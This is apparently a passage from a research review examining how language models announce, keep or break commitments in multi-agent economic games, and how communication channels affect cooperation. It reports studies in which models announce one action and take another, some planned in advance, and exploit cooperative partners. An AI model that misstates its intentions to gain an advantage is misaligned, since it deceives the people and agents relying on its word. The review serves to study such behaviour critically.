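But normally only the speaker can make a promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts only commitments that an agent makes in its own turn, and excludes text that it drafts on a user's behalf, such as an email. By that standard, a sentence that an experimenter attributes to a model is not the model's commitment, although the paper cites work by Shi and colleagues as an example of promise-breaking. The trust-game experiments suggest that people, too, feel bound mainly by their own word.

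Many of the assigned announcements are also ones that no sensible agent would follow. In the weakest-link game, a model might be told that it has announced an effort of 5 and that the lowest effort among the others is 2. Following the announcement would earn it 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. Reducing its effort to 2 would earn it 2 without lowering the others' payoffs.

A model that ignored its own announcements entirely would still match them by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and one time in six in the three games with six. It would therefore deviate in 50% and 83.3% of cases respectively, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini deviated at these rates in every game, so its choices give no sign that the announcements influenced them. The term "promise-breaking" suggests that the model weighed a promise against its interests, but there is little evidence that it did.

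Qwen3-30B deviated least, but this doesn't show that it was honest. In the weakest-link game, it stuck to its announcement in about 80% of all cases even though changing it would have raised its payoff without harming the group. Its answers were the least consistent, and all five attempts agreed in only 22% of cases. It may have tended to repeat the number in the prompt, much as Ellingsen and Östling's level-0 player carries out an arbitrary plan.

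In the July study, models chose their own announcements and broke them in about 49% of cases on average, not far below the April figure, but the rate depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement it made in the weakest-link game, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had departed from half of its assigned ones. These are different models, and only Opus played repeatedly with real partners, but the gap is a good reason not to predict how a model will treat its own announcements from how it treats assigned ones.

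### What the models wrote about their deviations

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, score the written reasoning behind 20,428 deviations in the April study. About half of the texts never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16% used words such as "lie" or "betray" or included strategic reasoning about the announcements. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its deviations, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

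Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models showed no awareness of breaking a promise depends on how one counts the neutral texts. Only four of the nine models showed no awareness in most of their deviations if neutral texts count as showing it, but all nine did if only the most explicit texts count.

The absence of the announcement from a model's reasoning is also weak evidence that the announcement did not affect its choice, since the instructions asked for brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. But the omission does make it hard to say that the model intended to deceive.

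The published examples also point to incapacity. In five of the six, the model wrote as if the other agents had already caught the fish they had only announced. A model that misreads the messages this way may see no risk in taking as many fish as the lake seems to allow. In one example, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its word and catching nothing, but the recorded catch was five. That catch was the most common of five answers, so the reasoning may have come from a different attempt.

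### Plan, announcement and action

In the July study, five agents played together for ten rounds. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, first in groups of a single model and then in mixed groups. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down its intended action, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones.
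3. Each agent saw all the announcements, along with its own earlier plan, and privately chose an action.

After each round, the agents saw everyone's choices and payoffs and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. They received these ratings, with short comments, when they made their next plan.

Each announcement combined a stated action with a message in the agent's own words. The stated action makes it much easier to measure whether the agent did what it announced. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found this with models that played poker. When two models had to mark their decision with a label, their actions contradicted it only 0.7% and 1.8% of the time. When software looked for the decision in their free text instead, the measured rates were 26% and 22%. The software often picked out an action that the model had mentioned only in passing.

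Shi and colleagues' commitment-breaking rate is the share of all choices in which an agent's action differs from its announcement, so it is 100% minus the announcement-action match. Their premeditation rate covers only the broken announcements:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the private plan ÷ all broken announcements

For example, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 29.2% of its choices in the volunteer's dilemma. Its announcement differed from its plan in 1.3% of all choices, so the premeditation rate was 1.3 ÷ 29.2, or about 4%. In games with six actions, an agent can also plan one number, announce another and choose a third. Shi and colleagues write that they don't count this as premeditated, although their formula would include it.

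The table shows the commitment-breaking rate for groups of a single model, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
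| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Each model's honesty varied by game. Llama usually took the action it had announced in the fishing game but almost never did in the bar game. GPT usually did so in the weakest-link game but almost never in the diner's dilemma.

### The same broken announcements, opposite choices

In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. If all five order the cheap dish, each earns 5 − 2 = 3. If all order the expensive one, each earns 10 − 8 = 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6 on the bill, or 1.20. Whatever the others order, the switch gains that diner 3.80 and costs each of the others 1.20. If only one diner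 orders the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.80 and the other four earn 1.80 each.

| Model | Announced | Ordered | Broke announcement | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Nearly always cheap | Always expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly always expensive | Nearly always cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Usually expensive after the first round | Nearly always expensive | 26.7% | 2.00 |

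GPT and Claude took the selfish action, while Llama cooperated almost every time. The match rate doesn't reflect this split. It makes GPT and Llama look unreliable and Claude look fairly honest, and Llama's was the lowest of the three. The premeditation rate doesn't separate GPT from Llama either, since it was nearly 100% for both. One has to read their plans to tell them apart, since GPT planned to order expensive and Llama planned to order cheap.

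Even GPT's record in these groups doesn't prove deliberate conflict. Its agents gave each other an average trust rating of 1.17 out of 5, so they may never have expected cooperation. Better evidence comes from groups in which one GPT agent played with four Llama agents and announced last. The GPT agent earned 6.31 on average and the Llama agents about 1.82, close to the payoffs that result when one diner exploits four cooperators. GPT evidently kept ordering the expensive dish while its partners nearly always cooperated.

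Llama's behaviour is harder to explain. Its agents trusted each other even less than GPT's did, with an average rating of 1.07, and the expensive option earns an agent more whatever the others order. They may have cared about the group's total, or failed to work out the payoffs. These broken announcements did the group no harm.

### Honesty without cooperation

A change in the match rate over time can be just as misleading. In the diner's dilemma, all of Claude's agents broke their announcements in the first round, and only 6% did in the second. The agents kept ordering the expensive meal but started announcing it, so the average payoff stayed at about 2.

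GPT and Claude both became more honest in the public-goods game, but their contributions moved in opposite directions. Each agent's average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so one can work out the contributions from the published payoffs.

| | Broke announcement, first round | Broke announcement, last round | Average contribution, first round | Average contribution, last round |
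|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 tokens | 0.1 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 tokens | 2.1 tokens |

An experimenter who saw only the match rates would have reported the same improvement in both groups.

GPT's agents in the weakest-link game had a similar problem. By the fourth round they broke only 1% of their announcements, yet they earned an average of 0.64 when each could have earned 5. They mostly did what they announced, but the efforts they announced were bad for the group, rather like the choices of the pairs in Agranov's unequal stag hunt who agreed to play safe.

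The match rate is even less informative when every agent announces the same thing. The three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) stated a strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 3% to 6% of runs. The mismatch rate was therefore the same as the rate of rule-breaking, and asking the models about their commitment beforehand added no information.

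### Changing course after hearing the others

An agent may also mean what it announces and then change its mind for a good reason. In the July study, every agent except the last to speak heard something new before acting. Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement "impulsive" if it matched the agent's private plan, but the agent may have been responding sensibly to the others.

In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent can have good reason to break its announcement. Volunteering has a payoff of 0, and not volunteering has an expected payoff of *r* − 5(1 − *r*), or 6*r* − 5, where *r* is the probability that somebody else volunteers. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore volunteer if *r* is below 5/6. If it announces that it will volunteer and then hears three others announce the same, it may reasonably decide that the group doesn't need it. An agent that announced it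 wouldn't volunteer may volunteer after all, and save the group from disaster, if it hears that nobody else will.

Nearly all of GPT's broken announcements in this game were "impulsive", but some may have followed the agent's plan. The planning stage asked agents how they would react to the others, but the premeditation rate uses only the single action they said they intended. An agent that planned to volunteer unless somebody else did would look impulsive when it held back as planned.

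Agents can miscoordinate badly when several of them break their announcements at once. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents broke their announcements and every one of them earned −5. Nearly all must have announced that they would volunteer, but none did. Any of them would have gained by volunteering if it had known the others' choices.

Experimenters can rule out a change of mind after the message by having the agent choose first. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 older models choose an action and then write a free message to a partner who had not yet chosen. In their stag hunt, models chose the safe action but announced the cooperative one in 244 trials, and chose the cooperative action but announced the safe one in 66. Random errors would have been more evenly balanced. The pattern fits Aumann's cautious player, who plays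 safe but still wants the partner to cooperate.

Taylor and Bergen also used a competitive game, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Of the 18 models, 11 misstated their choice more often when the partner could still react than when the partner had already chosen. This suggests that at least some false messages depended on whether they could influence the partner.

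### Models may not agree on what an announcement means

A broken announcement matters much more to an agent that treats announcements as commitments than to one that treats them as opening positions. Shi and colleagues think their models differed in this way, with GPT and Claude treating announcements as non-binding messages they could ignore, while Llama adjusted its choice to what the others had announced and did worse as a result.

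The payoffs in mixed groups fit part of this account. In the diner's dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT agents earned 0.82 on average, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. If the other four always order expensive, a Llama agent that orders cheap with probability *p* earns 2 − 3.8*p* on average and each of the others earns 2 + 1.2*p*. Under that assumption, Llama ordered cheap about 31% of the time with GPT and 52% of the time with Claude, compared with nearly always among other Llama agents.

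It is less clear that Llama ordered cheap because it believed the announcements. When Llama agents played only with each other, they ordered cheap even after nearly everyone had announced expensive. Shi and colleagues measured how often each model's choices matched the other model's announcements. In the groups with four Claude agents, Llama's choices matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, and Claude's choices matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. The higher figure does not establish that Claude was following Llama, because an agent that always orders expensive will match every announcement of "expensive" even if it ignores what others announce.

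Shi and colleagues suggest giving models explicit instructions about what announcements mean. If a mixed group cooperated once every agent was told that announcements were binding commitments, the earlier failure would look like a misunderstanding. If some agents still announced the cheap option and ordered the expensive one, deliberate conflict would be a more likely explanation.

### What a private plan adds

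Comparing an agent's announcement with its private plan, as well as with its action, can reveal an intention to mislead that the match rate would miss. In 22% of Claude's choices in the bar game, the announcement differed from the plan but the agent then did what it had announced, so the match rate counts these choices as honest.

Having agents announce an action before they choose can also expose behaviour that makes little strategic sense. In the bar game, Llama agents nearly always planned to stay home, announced that they would go and then stayed home. Only one choice in 1,000 was to go, and it earned 10. An agent that believed the others would go had reason to stay home, but these agents gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.14. They had little to gain by leaving the bar empty, so incapacity seems more likely than deliberate conflict.

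But the plan is text that the model generated, and it may not describe the process that produced the action. Shi and colleagues accept this and describe their measure as self-reported premeditation. They also showed each agent its plan again before it announced an action and before it acted. A model may have carried out the plan partly because it was in the prompt, so a close match between plan and action doesn't show that the plan expressed an intention the model already had.

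The planning stage may even have encouraged deception. It had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which could suggest that the answers should differ. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Poje and co-authors in which private deliberation made models more deceptive.

Wang's poker experiment shows that a written decision can predict an action well even when the stated reasons are poor. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It correctly restated a rule that required it to raise, but decided only to call because its hand looked weak. All but one of the 218 decisions that broke the model's stated rule in this way were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

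A plan such as "I'll order expensive because the others will" may therefore predict the agent's order well but be poor evidence of its motive. An experimenter could test the stated reason by changing what the agent is told about the others' orders and seeing whether its choice changes. Running some groups without the planning stage would also show whether writing a plan affects what the agents do.

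## Language models limited to one word, one sentence or numbers

A language model may act differently after writing a private plan or reading a message, even a meaningless one. A model chooses by continuing the text in its prompt, so any added text can shift its choice. Experiments with very short or meaningless messages help separate this effect from that of a message's content.

### One word among four hunters

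In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four models played a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3. If each of a player's three partners independently hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag earns that player 10*q*³ points on average, which beats the guaranteed 3 points for hunting hare only if *q* is above about 0.67.

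In some sessions, each model broadcast a single word of its own choice before everyone acted. The table shows the cooperation rates.

| Group | Silence | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. The models had in effect found for themselves the message that an intention menu would have offered. Some models tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which Madmoun and Lahlou found less effective because these words don't name an action. "Hunt" is especially unhelpful because both options in the game are hunts.

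The payoffs were the same with and without the channel, so these models weren't set on hunting hare whatever the others did, and miscoordination is the natural explanation. But the instructions differed. Models in the silent game were told to weigh risk against reward and predict what the others would do. Models with the channel were told to send a word that would help them coordinate, then asked whether the words they had received signalled an intent to cooperate. The silent prompt also specified ten rounds, while the prompts with the channel didn't give a number. Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, and Madmoun and Lahlou ran no sessions with meaningless words that could have shown how much. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reuses the instructions for the message stage, so its results could have the same problem.

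Madmoun and Lahlou also let models communicate in a public-goods game where players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, communication raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so the models must have spent and lost more tokens through punishment.

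When the game multiplied contributions by 4, the contribution rate rose from 55% to 100%. With four players, contributors then get back the token they put in, so they lose nothing by contributing, and the message doesn't need to offset any incentive to keep the token. Madmoun and Lahlou tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview only in this version, where cooperation went from 0% to 100%. They present this as support for their other findings, but it doesn't show how these models would play the stag hunt.

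### Few messages or fixed meanings

A one-word channel is narrow, but the sender can pick any word, and the receivers have to work out what it means for the game. An intention menu fixes both the available messages and their connection to the actions.

A channel can also allow a huge number of messages that have no agreed meaning. A list of ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 can take 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, forms. Players in Bochet and colleagues' public-goods game could also send only numbers, but everyone knew that a number stood for a possible contribution. A list of ten numbers with no such rule gives the sender far more options but is much harder for the receiver to interpret.

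Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, gave models a channel of this kind. They ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and the harmony game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather the other cleared it, but both do worst if neither does. In the harmony game, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

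The prompt made each agent either "cooperative" or "selfish", and neither knew the other's personality. Depending on the session, the agents

- played in silence,
- wrote messages in English,
- sent each other ten numbers,
- produced ten "random" numbers without being told that these were messages, or
- saw ten numbers from a random number generator, presented as the messages they had exchanged.

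Each kind of number list had a decimal version and a hexadecimal (base 16) version, which uses the digits 0–9 and A–F.

### The same channel with opposite effects

The table shows some of the largest differences in games played only once. Each percentage is the share of the two agents' combined choices that were cooperative.

| Model and personalities | Game | English messages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
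| GPT-4o, both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma | 14% | 0% in silence |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma | 33% | 74% on average without English |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 53% with ten decimal numbers as a message |
| GPT-4o, one selfish | Stag hunt | 35% | 52% in silence |
| DeepSeek-V3, one selfish | Stag hunt | 37% | 88% on average without English |
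| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Stag hunt | 4% | 59% with ten decimal numbers as a message |

In the prisoner's dilemma, conversation made selfish GPT-4o agents cooperate slightly more and selfish DeepSeek agents cooperate much less, so testing each model alone would lead to opposite conclusions about whether conversation helps. Without communication, the GPT-4o agents never cooperated, so their rate could only rise, while the DeepSeek agents usually cooperated even though the prompt called them selfish.

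The instructions for English messages told the agents to stay in character and be convincing. Staying in character can't fully explain DeepSeek's drop, because the instructions for sending numbers also required it, and DeepSeek's selfish agents still cooperated more than half the time when sending numbers. Writing or reading a selfish argument may have made the assigned personality matter more.

A fall in cooperation can even be a sign that communication worked. GPT-4o's 52% in the silent stag hunt is about what we would expect if the cooperative agent always hunted stag and the selfish one never did. If the selfish agent still never hunted stag when the two could exchange messages, the 35% means that the cooperative agent did so only 70% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma exchange published by Buscemi and colleagues, the selfish agent openly argued for defecting and then defected. If the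 cooperative agent received a similar message in the stag hunt, it had good reason to play safe, because that earns 2 and hunting alone earns nothing.

In one-off snowdrift games, however, GPT-4o's choices depended on the assigned personalities and hardly at all on the communication channel. Buscemi and colleagues published an earlier version of the paper in January 2026 with results for GPT-4o alone, because Claude and Mistral models had played too erratically for the study in preliminary tests. The later version added three models and showed that GPT-4o's responses to messages predicted those of other models poorly.

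*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a similar spread in larger groups. Public communication raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%. Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% once it could communicate, but Qwen's reached only 62% even with both public and private messages. Gemini's rate fell from 55.5% without communication to 31.5% when agents could send only private messages.

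### Numbers with a pattern but no clear meaning

Buscemi and colleagues measured how evenly the agents used different numbers. If *m* different numbers appear and *pᵢ* is the share of messages' entries taken up by number *i*, the normalised entropy is

−(Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log *m*.

The score is 1 if all the numbers are equally common and close to 0 if one of them dominates. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o scored 0.39 when it sent decimal numbers as a message and 0.96 when it was asked for random numbers. The random number generator scored 0.98.

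The low score reflects heavy repetition. When GPT-4o sent decimal numbers, the five most common ones made up at least 93% of its output in every one-off game, and these numbers were often payoffs. In the snowdrift game, each driver gets 3 if both cooperate, and a driver who lets the other do the work gets 5. In 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish agent, the cooperative one sent a row of 3s and the selfish one replied with a row of 5s. Each usually seemed to be naming the payoff it was aiming for.

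But the numbers did not reliably predict what the agents would do. In the stag hunt, the most common exchange, which happened 18 times, was a row of 4s from the cooperative agent and a row of 3s from the selfish one. The cooperative agent then hunted stag in nine of those games and hare in the other nine. In one prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Its partner continued the sequence correctly and then defected, so the reply showed that the partner had recognised the pattern but not what it intended to do.

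Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether agents' choices depended on the numbers they received, running a separate test for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format that had enough variation. With numbers from the generator, none of 53 combinations from the one-off games showed a significant link. With numbers that the agents sent as messages, 21 of 60 did, compared with about three expected by chance. With the models' own "random" numbers, 23 of 57 did, so the link appeared even without an instruction to communicate.

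These links may not all come from reading the partner's message. Both agents saw the whole exchange before choosing, and the second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. If the first agent tends to cooperate after sending 3s, and the second tends to answer 3s with 5s, the first agent's choices will be linked to the 5s it receives even if it ignores them. The generator's lists had no such connection to each other, so they don't rule this out.

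Random numbers could change agents' behaviour even though they carried no meaning. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 95% of the time on average in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 59% of the time when they saw numbers from the random number generator. Which numbers they saw made no measurable difference. In repeated snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish Claude agent, the agents cooperated more with generated numbers. They cooperated 33% of the time in the last round, compared with 8% when they sent English messages or chose the decimal numbers themselves.

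### A sentence that stops models from alternating

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* is about whether models stick to an action rather than whether they cooperate. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested four small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Pairs of agents played ten-round games of the same four kinds as in Buscemi and colleagues' study, without knowing when the game would end. In half the sessions, each agent sent one short sentence before every round. The prompt told agents not to disclose which action they chose, so the sentences weren't meant to announce intentions.

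The switching rate is the share of rounds, from the second onwards, in which an agent changes its action. Across all the games, messages cut it from 63.8% to 18.9%, but the four models differed greatly.

| Model | Silence | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Choosing randomly with fixed odds can't explain the 94% switching rate, because an agent doing that would switch at most half the time on average. Most Qwen agents alternated between the two actions, even in the harmony game, where cooperating always gives a higher payoff. In 591 of 600 silent pairs in that game, both agents switched every round. This is incapacity rather than miscoordination or conflict. The models may have tended not to repeat their last answer, though Lorè and colleagues didn't test this.

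The agents also cooperated more when they could send messages. The rate rose from 59% to 82% in the prisoner's dilemma and almost as much, from 70% to 90%, in the harmony game, which has no dilemma to solve. The increase may therefore not show that messages help agents resolve a social dilemma. Every game also labelled the cooperative action A and listed it first. Messages may have encouraged cooperation, or they may have stopped the alternation and left the models choosing the first option. Lorè and colleagues didn't rerun the games with the labels swapped.

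### Replaying a choice with a different message

To find out what in the messages steadied the models, Lorè and colleagues went back to 38,400 choices from games with messages. They kept the earlier history of each game the same, replaced only the latest message and recalculated how likely the model was to choose A. If that probability is *p* in one round and *r* in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

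*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

This formula shows how text can make a model's choices more consistent without giving it any information about its partner. If the model chooses A with probability 0.5 in both rounds, the chance of a switch is 50%. If some irrelevant text raises the probability to 0.9 in both rounds, the chance of a switch falls to 18%.

The irrelevant text in the experiment consisted of a few plain facts, such as "The sky is blue." One version of the prompt introduced it as unrelated text, and another as a message from the partner. The table shows how much each version lowered the chance of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

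| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Plain facts, introduced as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Plain facts, introduced as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, unrelated facts had more than half the effect of a real message, and for Falcon they had about the same effect. But the same facts made every model less steady when they seemed to come from the partner. How much of the effect is due to content therefore depends on the comparison. For Qwen, the real message did 5.5 points better than unrelated facts, but 21.1 points better than unrelated facts that seemed to come from the partner. The second comparison keeps the apparent sender the same, but it could exaggerate the benefit of a normal message, because a partner oddly announcing that the sky is blue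 may in itself make a model less steady.

Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points in actual play, but in the replay the latest message had almost no immediate effect. Lorè and colleagues think that earlier messages, or the model's own messages, built up an effect over the rounds. The replay can't fully capture this because its "no message" version removes only the latest message and keeps the rest of the history.

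Other tests suggest that content does matter. Lorè and colleagues gave the models either a message about mutual benefit or one about the sender's own score, and varied what the partner had supposedly done in the previous round. Compared with the mutual-benefit message, the selfish one made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch if the partner had cooperated, but 24.3 points less likely if the partner had defected.

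The researchers also measured how the internal activity of two of the models differed after the two kinds of message. They then removed the component of the activity that carried this difference whenever the model chose an action in the prisoner's dilemma. At the most sensitive layer, this raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. But they didn't try removing a random component of the same size, so the effect might not have been specific to the meaning of the messages.

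Outside games, irrelevant input changes can also be mistaken for communication. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that input changes with no answer-specific content reproduced a median of 76% of the potential gain measured with another agent's real messages.

### One word instead of a sentence

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the same four small models, compared one-sentence messages with single words in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It framed the game in six ways, for example as business competition or a friendship, giving 24 combinations of model and framing. One-sentence messages made play significantly steadier in 17 combinations, and single words did so in 13. Falcon accounted for three of the four lost effects, as single words didn't make its play significantly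 steadier in any framing.

Their measure was how far the average cooperation rate deviated from a smooth curve over the ten rounds. This can miss alternation. If half the agents play A, B, A, B and the other half play B, A, B, A, the average is flat and the population looks steady. Counting each agent's switches, as the later study did, avoids the problem.

Single words did worse in networks of 50 agents, where each agent chose an action towards every neighbour but sent them all the same message. In randomly connected networks, Qwen and Gemma were significantly less steady with single words than with no messages, but sentences did not have this effect. Falcon became steadier with either format. Lore and Heydari conclude that no communication may be better than a very limited channel, but they ran only ten networks per model in each setting. One word sent to every neighbour is also a poor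 way to announce an action towards any one of them, so broadcasting may have caused the problem as much as brevity did.

Random sampling was not the only cause of the fluctuations. When Lore and Heydari set the models to always pick their most likely answer, Qwen and Granite still fluctuated without messages, and messages removed most of that fluctuation. Falcon and Gemma were already steady without messages, but messages made both fluctuate when the prompt described the players as friends.

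### What a change in outcome can mean

If models cooperate more after an experimenter adds a communication channel because of what they learn about each other from the messages, their earlier failure was probably miscoordination. If unrelated text would have increased cooperation as much, incapacity is more likely, because the models' choices depended on something irrelevant to the game. The size and direction of the change may also reflect the model's default behaviour, as with the selfish GPT-4o and DeepSeek agents, in which case the result is weak evidence about communication between other models.

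In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, the one-word messages most likely raised cooperation because of their content. "Stag" names an action that benefits players only if everyone takes it, and the models usually sent that word when they succeeded. If random words had raised cooperation nearly as much, this explanation would be much weaker.

The evidence that unrelated text steadies models comes from systems with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far less capable than current frontier models. Lore and Heydari chose small models partly because they are volatile, reasoning that a method that steadies them should offer a baseline for stronger ones. But a model that doesn't switch between choices has little to gain from steadying. Without messages, Falcon and Gemma switched much less than Qwen and Granite, and messages helped them much less. Shi and colleagues found that frontier models can break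 the commitments they announce, but that doesn't mean an unrelated sentence about the colour of the sky would change their choices. Researchers would have to repeat the dummy-text test on those models to find out.

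## Open language in repeated games, bargaining and shared coding

When players meet repeatedly, they can promise more than their next action, such as "I'll cooperate for as long as you do." A menu that lists only the actions for a single round has no such message. In longer tasks, agents also describe their options, negotiate terms and divide up work, and what they write can help explain why they failed.

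### Rules instead of actions

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player following the well-known tit-for-tat rule cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, checked whether players who announced such rules followed them. In their game, each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other player gets nothing. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

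Suppose one player says "I will cooperate." In the first round, this is true both of a player who follows tit-for-tat and of one who cooperates whatever happens. But the difference matters to the partner, whose expected points over the whole game are these:

| Speaker's plan | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever happens | 150 | 185 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 105 |

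Against tit-for-tat, a partner who always defects gets on average 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four. A selfish partner who hears the rule therefore has a reason to cooperate, while one who hears only the first action can't tell whether defecting would earn more points.

In the experiment, 180 people each played seven games against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. Some played in silence, some could chat with it before the first round of each game, and some could chat before every round. Another 54 people played each other and chatted before every round.

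| | AI, silence | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' cooperation rate | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| Chats in which the participant stated a rule | – | 20.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Chats in which GPT-5.2 stated a rule | – | 98.2% | 80.4% | – |

In games with one chat, players who announced tit-for-tat acted on it in the first round 95.9% of the time. This is a weak test, because in the first round the rule just means cooperating, but their actions also fitted it in 95.8% of later rounds. With a chat before every round, the next action fitted tit-for-tat 89.6% of the time. These figures mostly describe GPT-5.2, which made about 250 of the 268 tit-for-tat announcements with one chat and 436 of the 443 with a chat before every round.

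Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in which a player made a threat just after their partner defected. People made only about 14 threats in that treatment, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108. Some of the threats that weren't carried out may not have been bluffs, because a player who writes "defect again and I'll defect too" is offering another chance and can cooperate in the next round without going back on the threat.

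It is hard to say which cause of failure the chat removed. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in almost every game, even without chat, so people who kept defecting had seen that it was willing to cooperate. Some may have been trying to exploit it, which would be deliberate conflict. Others may not have realised that it would retaliate, and could have learned this when it stated its tit-for-tat rule. Since cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat, even a selfish person had reason to start cooperating after hearing the rule. But when people played each other, they cooperated 76% of the time, even though their messages were very short and never stated a conditional rule.

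When people played with GPT-5.2, chatting before every round raised cooperation barely more than chatting once. In the earlier experiment with human pairs, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adapted, chatting before every round added about 11 percentage points over a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair an agreement after someone has defected. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so fewer agreements needed repair.

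### A model that called defection cooperation

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what models say after a round of the prisoner's dilemma. They paired each of four models with a copy of itself and told both agents what had supposedly happened in the previous round. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. Both agents saw these messages and reasons before choosing again.

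Option A was defection and option B was cooperation. In the standard version, each agent received a penalty of 2 if both chose B and 6 if both chose A. If they chose differently, the agent that chose A received no penalty and the other received a penalty of 10.

In one exchange, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent apologised and wrote, "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward to minimize our penalties." Its partner also proposed option A as a way to "settle into cooperation". Both then chose A and received higher penalties than they would have if both had chosen B.

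An agent that wanted to exploit its partner would have recommended B, because its own penalty was lower when the partner chose B, whatever it chose itself. If the agent chose A, its penalty would be 0 if the partner chose B and 6 if the partner chose A. If it chose B, its penalty would be 2 or 10, respectively. Recommending A was therefore against the agent's own interest. The most likely explanation is that it had misread which option was cooperative, which is a form of incapacity.

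An action menu would have hidden this mistake, because the agent would have announced A, chosen A and looked like an honest defector. If the menu had offered "I will cooperate" instead, the agent might have sent that message and then chosen A, which would have looked like a broken promise.

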